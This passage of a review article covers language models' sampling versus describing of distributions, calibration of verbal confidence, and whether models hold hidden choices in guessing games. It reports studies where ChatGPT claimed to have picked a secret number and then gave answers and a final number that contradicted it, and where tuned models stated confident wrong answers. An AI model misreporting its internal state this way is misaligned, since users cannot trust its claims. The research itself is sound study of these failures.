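All these prompts state the target distribution. A model that reads "70%" and "30%" and then writes 0.7 and 0.3 may only be repeating the prompt, and writing the list requires little more than converting the percentages into 14 As and 6 Bs. If so, the error of 0.03 shows only that GPT-4o knows the distribution in the weak sense of being able to restate an instruction.

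Some tasks state the target distribution in the prompt but can't be solved by repeating it. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate 100 flips for each of 11 coins, whose probability of a 1 ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They paired each set of flips with every probability and asked Llama 3.1 70B whether the flips came from a coin with that probability. The model reliably rejected wrong pairings and made few errors on right ones. But when the model generated the flips itself, it often judged that they didn't fit the coin it had tried to imitate, except where the probability was 0 or 1.

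Using the same model as judge and sampler is a limitation, but the frequencies alone also show the bias. Over 101 stated probabilities, the model's flip frequencies were off by 0.25 on average when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 0.12 with the best wording that gave both probabilities. Both wordings specify the same coin, so a model that first worked out the distribution and then drew from it would give the same results for both.

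### Survey answers that the prompt does not give

Tasks that leave out the target provide a stronger reply to the objection. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions, each with five ordered answers, from OpinionQA, a collection of questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. To sample answers, they gave GPT-4o 100 short personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked each persona every question once. To get a description of the distribution, they asked GPT-4o for the population's answer percentages in a single call, without personas.

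The personas' pooled answers differed from the real survey results by a mean TV of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for the description. Chance explains little of the personas' error, since 100 fair draws among five answers would be off by about 0.08 at most. Nor does the choice of personas explain it, because personas matched to the people who answered each question gave an error of 0.48, which was not significantly different. In three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the error was 0.44 to 0.53 for sampling and 0.24 to 0.29 for describing.

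Jang and colleagues also put 20 of the questions to each of five personas, asking each question 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 of the 100 persona-question pairs, and one answer made up more than 90% of replies in 80 pairs. This repetition is a fault because the method treats each call as a draw from the group of people who fit the persona, and a persona with six attributes fits a great many people, who disagree with one another. A single real person asked the same question 50 times would probably repeat themselves too.

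These results are hard to explain as copying from the prompt, but they have two weaknesses. The describing prompt changed the form of the answer and also dropped the personas, so stereotyped personas could account for part of the difference. GPT-4o may also have recalled some of Pew's published results from its training text, although the recalled percentages would still be knowledge that the samples did not reflect.

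Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, largely avoid both problems. They had each model express the opinions of the same group, such as Democrats or women, in up to three ways: as written percentages, as a list of 30 simulated answers, and through the token probabilities of the answer letters. They used American and international opinion surveys, along with a new survey of their own in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models are very unlikely to have seen those ratings in training.

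| Model | TV, written percentages | TV, list of 30 | TV, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not measured |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The token probabilities did worse than a guess that all answers were equally common, which uses no information about the group and has an error of 0.363. The lists did better than this guess but had 9 to 44% more error than the written percentages. Part of that difference comes from the length of the lists, because even 30 draws from the real answers would have an error of 0.115. This sampling error could explain the whole difference for GPT-3.5, which is only 0.027, but it doesn't affect token probabilities.

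Some prompts only named the group, and others also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table averages over both kinds of prompt. Neither kind included the group's percentages for the question being asked.

When Meister and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's token probabilities with a temperature, the error fell from 0.550 to 0.273, close to that of the written percentages. The token probabilities therefore already contained much of the information about the group's opinions, but were far too concentrated. This counts against a sharp division between what a model knows and what its token probabilities contain. However, the same correction barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose error fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

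The descriptions are only moderately accurate. On the American opinion questions and the book ratings, GPT-4's written percentages missed by 0.204, while people who guessed a group's answers missed by 0.250. Meister and colleagues consider the human guesses a weak standard, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of groups they don't belong to.

On nine tasks in *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with people's behaviour, most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they wrote it out than when researchers pooled their simulated answers. Centaur-70B, which its developers trained on people's choices in psychological experiments, reversed this pattern, ranking second among the models at simulating and last at describing. Most models may therefore be better at describing because of what developers train them to do.

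### A small model that names distributions but cannot write them out

Arabi and colleagues report results that only partly fit the split. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, before training it to sample better. In one test, the model was given a description of a random process and had to name the distribution and give its parameters. For five of six common distribution families, it answered correctly for 90 to 100% of the targets.

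The model sampled poorly. When the prompt said that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678, about 136 times the stated value. Lack of variety alone doesn't explain this error, because always answering tails would have matched the target almost perfectly. For 27 targets with at most 12 possible outcomes, Arabi and colleagues calculated the model's answer distribution exactly and found a median total variation distance of 0.37 from the target.

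The same objection about copying applies to the naming test. One of its prompts describes repeated trials, "each succeeding with probability 0.551", and the model must name the distribution and give its parameter. The model has to recognise the geometric distribution, which describes the number of trials up to the first success, but it can copy the 0.551 from the prompt.

Writing out the probabilities takes more work. Suppose the outcome is the highest of three four-sided dice. The probability that the highest die shows $x$ is

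$$P(x) = \left(\frac{x}{4}\right)^3 - \left(\frac{x-1}{4}\right)^3$$

which gives 1/64, 7/64, 19/64 and 37/64 for the outcomes 1 to 4. A model can name this distribution, and even repeat the formula, without being able to work out these four numbers.

Arabi and colleagues asked the same small model for five possible outcomes with their probabilities, on 100 targets that included such dice. With one version of the prompt, the model gave every outcome a probability of zero on 46 targets and listed only impossible outcomes on another 14. Among the lists that a program could read, the median TV from the target was 0.71. The model's draws on these targets did no worse, with a median TV of 0.59 after subtracting the error a perfect sampler would show. The model could name many distributions but could not accurately write out their probabilities or sample from them.

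The result limits the claim that models can describe what they can't sample, but doesn't refute it. The naming test and the probability lists mostly used different families of distributions, so they don't show that the model failed to write out the same distributions it had named. A list of five outcomes also can't cover a target with many more. Arabi and colleagues tested written lists only in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they note that others have found that such lists work better in larger models. In the other experiments, the models that described distributions well were larger, and most of their targets had no more than five options, so it is unclear whether the models' size or the simplicity of the targets made the difference.

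### What "knows but cannot do" may mean

When a model is asked to describe the 70/30 target, a reply that gives A 70% and B 30% is right every time, so the model does best if it always writes that reply or an equivalent one. To sample correctly, it would have to reply A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and neither reply is right or wrong by itself. Xiao and colleagues write that sampling "lacks per-instance ground truth", and Arabi and colleagues also note that a draw has no correct answer to check.

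A strong tendency to settle on one reply can therefore help a model describe a distribution, where one reply is best, and also make it fail at sampling, where the probability has to stay divided among several replies. The swap test fits this explanation, because GPT-4o used the percentages to find the most likely option and then always gave it. The one-entry list also fits, since it fails even though the request differs from a successful one only in its length. The explanation doesn't cover the small model's 0.678 for heads, which was neither concentrated on one answer nor close to the target.

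Larger models know many distributions they can't sample from, in the modest sense that they can write them out on request, sometimes when the prompt doesn't contain them, and a program can sample from what they write. A stronger claim is that the network uses one representation of the distribution for both tasks, correctly when describing it and incorrectly when sampling from it. Comparing replies can't establish this, because the network might process the two requests quite differently. People show a similar gap between knowing and sampling, since someone can know that a coin is fair and still write down a sequence of flips that alternates too often.

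When researchers simulate survey respondents, the results depend heavily on whether they ask the model for single answers or for percentages. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) calls for drawing each answer from the model's probabilities, because always taking the most likely answer discards variation, but drawing helps little if one answer has nearly all the probability. Asking the model to write percentages avoids this problem. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) has each persona write out a distribution and averages the results. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) finds that quicker methods can match or beat the usual practice of one call per simulated answer. But percentages for each question don't show which answers belong to the same person. If half of a population supports a tax cut and half supports a new railway, these could be the same people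 or two separate groups. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) criticises the usual evaluations for checking simulated answers one question at a time, which misses how whole sets of answers vary across people.

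## Stated percentages compared with token probabilities and answer frequencies

When a model answers a factual question, it can also write how sure it is, as in "I am 70% sure". This percentage can be compared with the probabilities behind the answer, as with random choices. But a factual question has a right answer, and the percentage usually means the chance that the model's answer is correct.

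Suppose someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened. The model answers "1887" and, when asked how likely this is to be right, writes 80%. The network gave the tokens of "1887" a probability of 97%, and 95 of 100 independent calls return the same year. The token probability and the answer frequency both describe the model's output, but they can differ because the token probability covers only one wording of the answer, while the frequency includes every wording that gives 1887.

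One question can't show whether 80% was a good estimate, since 1887 is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore look at many answers together. A score is calibrated if, among all answers with score $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

Say the model produces the same three numbers on 1,000 such questions and is right on 750. The written percentage is then off by 5 points, the answer frequency by 20 and the token probability by 22. When scores vary, researchers usually sort the answers into bins $B_m$ of similar score and average the errors, which gives the expected calibration error, or ECE:

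$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$N$ is the number of answers, acc is the share of correct answers in a bin, and conf is the bin's mean score. In the example, each of the three scores uses only one bin, so their ECEs are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.22.

A score can have a low ECE and still not help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model wrote 75% after every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the scores to tell which 250 answers were wrong. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

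### Estimates about the world and about the model

The written 80% is the model's stated probability that the bridge opened in 1887, while the 95% is how often the model gives that year. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70% and must answer yes or no does best to say yes every time, so a stated 70% is compatible with an answer frequency of 100%. The 15-point gap in the bridge example is therefore not a mistake by itself. If the model had instead written that it had an 80% chance of answering 1887 again, it would have been predicting its own next answer, and the 95% frequency would show that prediction to be wrong.

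A stated chance of solving a problem depends on both the world and the model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its mean stated chance was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. A calibrated score stays calibrated when someone keeps only the high values, so the selection doesn't explain the gap. But the result covers only problems that the model rated at 50% or higher.

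### What current models write

Models differ a good deal in how they use the scale. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test with questions about satellite images, had each model report a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer:

| Model | Answers at 0.9 or above | Of these, right | Answers below 0.7 | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 4.3% | 80.8% |
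| GPT-6 Luna | 20.6% | 80.5% | 35.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 100% | 44.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 37.4% | 79.0% |

Overconfidence is common but not universal. Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident, while the two Claude models were too cautious, at least at the low end. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 when the relevant evidence was buried.

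Models also favour certain numbers when they write percentages. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), each of six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases, and GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95. Such unevenness would be a fault in random numbers, but a model that is nearly always right should nearly always write a high percentage. However, a reply of "95%" doesn't show how much probability the network gave to other digits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over those digit probabilities. With Qwen3-32B, this produced at least 630 different confidence values on each dataset, compared with at most 12 in the written replies.

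### Written percentages against token probabilities

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared written percentages with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-235B answered without written reasoning. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and the test, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for written percentages. On one of the two tests, Gemma 4 gave 100 as its percentage more than 98% of the time.

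In a second stage, Kumaran showed each model its own answer and asked it either to pass the answer on to a user or to reply "I don't know". The written percentages predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.20 AUROC, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. Written confidence followed the same pattern in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Kumaran concludes that written confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer. The format may explain part of this pattern, since the model gives both the percentage and the later choice in reply to a question about a finished answer, while the token probability comes from producing the answer.

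Other comparisons have had different results. Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that written percentages were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, according to Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions. Kim and Kang attribute such disagreements partly to the fact that an answer's probability depends on the text before it. They took answers and written percentages from five open models on four datasets, then measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts.

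| Score for the same answers | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The written percentage has a higher AUROC than the token probability after one prompt and a lower one after the other. Although the ECEs are nearly equal, the token probabilities erred in opposite directions after the two prompts. They averaged 0.149 after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was always too high. Changing the prompt reversed which score was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

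How the two scores compare also depends on the language of the question. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), written confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated on a multiple-choice test in English. On the same test in African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for written confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities.

### Asking for a probability is not measuring one

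When a model is asked for a percentage, it makes a new prediction, and the digits it produces need not match the probability it gave its earlier answer. Hu and Levy made a related point in *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models* (2023). Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues write in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* that Hu and Levy distinguish a model's probabilities for completing text from its probabilities for answering questions, and consider the second kind unreliable.

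Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where written confidence comes from inside Gemma 3 27B. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in written confidence, while the network's internal activity at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. When they copied this activity from a low-confidence answer to the same position after a high-confidence answer, the written confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. This suggests that the network assesses an answer right after processing it, before any request for a percentage, and that the assessment draws on more than the answer's token probability.

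### Answer frequencies before and after post-training

Answer frequencies describe how a model behaves, but in base models they are also good estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies per question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence score. Across four sets of trivia and mathematics questions, this score was well calibrated in nearly all the base models that answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

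Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model gives its main answer 70% of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the main answer's probability on those questions would improve the model's predictions, so training should remove the mismatch if the network can easily learn the correction. To learn it, the network must be able to predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small additions to Qwen2.5 base models to predict these distributions, and found better calibration where the prediction was easier. Base models were underconfident in mathematics with written reasoning, where a model often can't predict its final answer in advance. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the replies.

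Post-training often breaks this calibration, usually by making the model overconfident. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, a preference method. This fits the explanation, because supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text and DPO does not.

Token probabilities change in the same direction. Kadavath and colleagues had reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that they were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) then showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions before post-training and much worse calibration after it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, repeated the comparison on five newer pairs of models, with about 22,000 factual questions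 that had no answer options:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Wrong at 0.95 or above, base | Wrong at 0.95 or above, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

Right answers with a score of at least 0.95 also became more common, so the tuned models were more certain in general, but wrong answers with such scores increased faster. For Qwen3-8B, the share of these near-certain answers that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 25.6%. If the scores were calibrated, it would be at most 5%. The chat format accounts for some of the increase, but three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as their base versions when given the base models' plain prompts.

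The score in this study is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. It can be higher than the probability of the whole answer. A four-token answer with a score of 0.95 has a probability of 0.81, so the ECEs depend partly on this choice of score.

Huang and colleagues also drew ten new replies to each question that had produced a near-certain error. The tuned models repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of the errors. For those repeated errors, the token probability and the answer frequency agree, but both are misleading.

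### Repeated answers from reasoning models

Because written reasoning can settle an answer before the model gives it, studies of reasoning models often use repeated answers rather than token probabilities. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 sets of questions. These are the average AUROCs:

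| Score | Mathematics | Other science and technology | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage, one reply | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement among eight replies | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Written percentage, averaged over eight replies | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both scores combined, two replies | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining the written percentages with the answer frequencies from two replies did better than using either score alone with eight replies. Each score must therefore contain information about correctness that the other lacks.

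Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, also found that written percentages separated right from wrong answers better than agreement did, using Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. The percentages had AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.956, against 0.790 and 0.765 for agreement with three further replies. The models made only eight and nine errors, too few for a precise ranking, but they repeated six of these 17 errors in all three further replies. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement was clearly better than written confidence for open models, though it took about ten times as much computation. Neither score is reliably better across models and tests.

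On multiple-choice questions, agreement can also come from a preference for options in a particular position. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffled the options of difficult science questions and found that the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%.

Measures of a model's internal confidence also disagree with each other. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, rated how decisive reasoning models sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with three measures of internal confidence. On one set of expert questions, QwQ-32B was right 11% of the time and its wording scored 0.55. Its internal confidence was 0.61 when measured from token probabilities, 0.70 from resampled steps and 0.82 with a method that also used the network's hidden states.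 Whether the wording faithfully expressed the model's confidence therefore depends on which measure is used.

### Training the numbers to match

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, tried to make written percentages match token probabilities. They took a model's replies, replaced the written percentage with the token probability of the chosen option, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the edited version more likely than the original. The average gap shrank from 9.9 to 5.0 points in Gemma-2-9B, but grew from 23.0 to 48.9 in Mistral-7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma's improvement may be partly superficial, because its written percentages and token probabilities were both mostly above 90% before training, and training may have just pushed more of them there.

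Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence percentage based on how many of the ten answers were right. The preregistered version trained only on questions where the most common answer was right. It failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509, because nearly all the training examples had high percentages. A later, exploratory version included the other questions and reached 0.774. But the model then wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and it was right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%. Its accuracy on the questions also fell, from 57% to 50%.

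A third approach rewards the written percentage for matching correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, to the usual reward for a right answer. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model writes $q$, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big]$$

For a given answer, this is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. In practice, however, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration when it varied the weight of the penalty.

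Even if this training worked perfectly, it would not make the written percentage equal the answer frequency. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%. Giving the first and writing 70% earns an average reward of 0.49, while giving the second and writing 30% earns 0.09. The best policy is to give the first answer every time, with a stated confidence of 70% and an answer frequency of 100%.

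## Whether a choice exists before the answer, and whether the model can report it

When a model writes "I'll choose randomly" or "I've thought of a number", its answer is not yet in the text, whereas a percentage about a finished answer describes something already there. The evidence seems to conflict on whether the network has settled on an answer before writing it. Experiments on the internals of tuned models show that the content of a reply is often predictable before its first token. But when a model has to keep a number secret during a game, it usually behaves as if it had not chosen one.

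### An edit that outlasts the first digit

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) traces Qwen3-4B's choice between 17 and 15 when given the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]". The model writes numbers digit by digit, so both answers begin with a 1. Among valid answers, 17 had a probability of 59.6% and 15 had 40.4%.

Huang and Liu then changed a single neuron, one of the many intermediate values that each layer computes. They raised its value from about −9.9 to −8.0 only while the network processed the last token before the answer. With the software set to always pick the most likely token, the edited model still wrote 1 first, but then wrote 5 instead of 7.

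Both runs had 1 as the first digit but differed in the second, so some information from the edited step must have carried past the 1. For every token it processes, a transformer stores two lists of numbers in each layer, known as keys and values. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier position, then combines the values using those weights. The edit changed the keys and values at its own position in the six layers above the neuron, and the network used them when it processed the 1. Swapping all these keys and values between the two runs also swapped the second digits, which was guaranteed because the runs differed nowhere else. Swapping them in only two of the six layers produced about 68% of the shift in the log-odds between 7 and 5. In those two layers, the values alone produced about 54% and the keys about 14%.

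The stored state can therefore favour one complete answer over another that starts with the same digit, but in this case it favoured neither by much. The edit changed the odds of 7 against 5 from 1.48 to 0.97, and the probability of 17 from 60% to 49%. With or without the edit, sampling at a temperature of 1 would often have produced each answer, depending on the random draw for the second digit.

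The near tie also limits how far the result extends. Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which any of their edits changed the most likely answer. In the median prompt, one of the two numbers was nearly 400 million times as likely as the other. On a new wording, a slightly stronger edit reduced the odds of 7 against 5 from about 56,000 to 1 to 39,000 to 1, and the answer stayed 17. Only one of twelve further wordings met the conditions for the test, and its answer also stayed 17. The experiment also tracks a change that the researchers imposed, and they leave open where the model's normal preference for 17 comes from.

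They also checked how much the neuron contributes to ordinary differences between prompts. Asking for a random number instead of just a number changes the model's answer distribution. Copying the neuron's value from one prompt to the other moved the distribution slightly in the wrong direction. Copying the layer's whole output at the same position closed 42% of the gap between the distributions in Qwen3-4B and 35% in Qwen3-8B, as measured by a distance between distributions. So the word "random" does affect the network's state just before the answer, but this neuron accounts for little of the effect.

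### Topics that are predictable before the first word

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied longer replies, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and drew 50 replies to each from a base model and its tuned version at temperature 1. For all eight prompts, the tuned model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and its most common topic made up a larger share of them. They describe the tuned model as committing to a topic before the first token.

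This is the same pattern as with favourite numbers. By itself, it shows that the prompt largely determines the topic, but not that the network has stored a plan. A second experiment tested for a plan by interfering with it. The researchers supplied the first few words of the reply, called a prefill, and had the model continue. The prefill "Haggis is", for example, came from the model's own reply to a request to describe haggis. The researchers placed it either after that request or after the open request to think of a food, and measured the average entropy of the next-token probabilities from the 6th to the 300th token, in ten continuations per condition.

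If the tuned model had already chosen another food, a prefilled opening about haggis should disrupt its reply more after the open request. Its entropy was higher after that request in all eight domains. The base model's entropy was lower after the open request, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a reply that could otherwise have been about anything.

The comparison still changes two things at once, because the request to describe haggis also sets the topic. A stricter test would keep the open request and compare a prefill about the model's usual food with one about another food. If entropy rose only with the second, the clash with an expected topic would be a much more likely cause.

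Models can also roughly adjust how spread out their answers are. In *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction*, Baroni, Ayonrinde and colleagues (2026) asked open models to choose between two options with no correct answer and told them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models shifted their entropy in the requested direction, and more explicit prompts worked better. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied these instructions. Adding or subtracting it changed the entropy even without an instruction.

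A fair random choice would need this kind of control, because the network can prepare only an even spread of probability in advance. However, the result doesn't show how close models can get to a particular target.

### Thinking of a number without writing it down

In twenty questions, one player secretly chooses an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot in the first role generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, rather than selecting an object and keeping to it, and that many objects remain possible until the end.

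Shanahan and colleagues suggest a test. When the guesser gives up and the model names its object, the user can regenerate that reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers, which couldn't happen if it had fixed an object at the start. They add that a system could easily avoid the problem by writing the object down in a hidden monologue.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains why writing the number down matters by going through the places where a chat system could keep it during a game. The weights are the same for all users and don't change during a conversation. Writing the number in the visible transcript would reveal it. The stored keys and values are fully determined by the tokens and the weights, so they contain no choice that the text doesn't already imply. Hidden reasoning could contain a number, but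 many systems delete that reasoning after each turn. Some newer ones keep it, including recent Claude models by default.

They tested ChatGPT Voice in November 2026 with a game in which the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but misplaced. There are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers, so a program can list all those that still fit the host's answers. In all five games, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, then first contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, only 73685 fit its first six answers, but when the player guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT named one that contradicted most of its answers in four games, and said it had forgotten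 in the other.

Mistakes in comparing digits are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though they could cause some contradictions even if the host had a fixed number. The numbers the model named at the end fit its answers very badly, and one contradicted all eight answers.

A game without contradictions would not prove that a number existed, either. Let $C$ be the set of numbers that fit all answers so far, and let $f(s,g)$ be the correct reply to guess $g$ if the secret is $s$. A host with no secret could give each reply $r$ with probability

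$$P(r \mid \text{game so far}) = \frac{|\{s \in C : f(s,g)=r\}|}{|C|}$$

Each reply leaves at least one possible number, so this host's replies never contradict each other. An honest host who picked a secret at random from the 27,216 numbers, with equal chances, would give the same replies with the same probabilities, because every number in $C$ would still be equally likely to be the secret. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. To prove that a number was fixed, a host would have to commit to it in advance. They propose having ordinary software draw the number and publish a code computed from it, which the player can check at the end.

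### Asking about the hidden choice directly

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by copying the conversation and continuing each copy differently. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the other player guesses letters. After four turns with the model as host, the researchers asked it to reveal its word in one copy. In the others, they asked whether it was thinking of a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the game so far, including the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed only the revealed word. They also ran a version in which the model played a patient with a secret illness, with 50 games for each model and condition.

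| Model | Hangman, reasoning deleted | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning deleted | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Keeping the written reasoning between turns nearly solved the problem in Hangman, but it helped Qwen3 32B very little when the secret was an illness. A place to store the secret is therefore not always enough.

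*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simpler task. When the prompt told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options, its later answers were spread across all ten. When the context stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model put about 99.9% of its answer probability on number 8. Once the model had written down its own choice, it kept to that choice in about 99% of continuations.

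Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a property of probabilities to test 17 models. The prompt asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each. A model that has fixed one number $x$ and answers honestly says yes only when the question names $x$. The probabilities of a yes must therefore add up to one:

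$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x=i) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. After stating that they had thought of a number, these models answered "no" almost every time they were asked about a possible number, and seven of them never answered "yes". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64.

Three models had sums close to one: Llama 3.1 8B with 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.09, and Llama 3.1 405B with 1.20. But a sum near one doesn't establish that a model has a hidden number. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, GPT-4o's sum rose to 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and fell to 0.08 for numbers up to 20. If GPT-4o had fixed on a number, the sum would have stayed at one, so the 1.09 for numbers up to 10 looks like a coincidence.

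Two other tests from the same study are weaker evidence. In one, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, but it also did so in 79% when the prompt named the object at every step, so most of the failures probably came from wrong comparisons rather than from not having chosen an object. In the other test, a number trick, the model imagines four numbers and rearranges them, and two of the results must match at the end. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials, but the trick works with any four starting numbers, so a reasoning model could make them up at the last question and still succeed.

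### How both findings can be true

The early commitments and the missing secrets are compatible, because they concern different ways for a choice to exist. Suppose a network has settled on a number $c$ that nobody has written down. Since the network's computation involves no chance, $c$ is a function of the text, and its entropy given the text is

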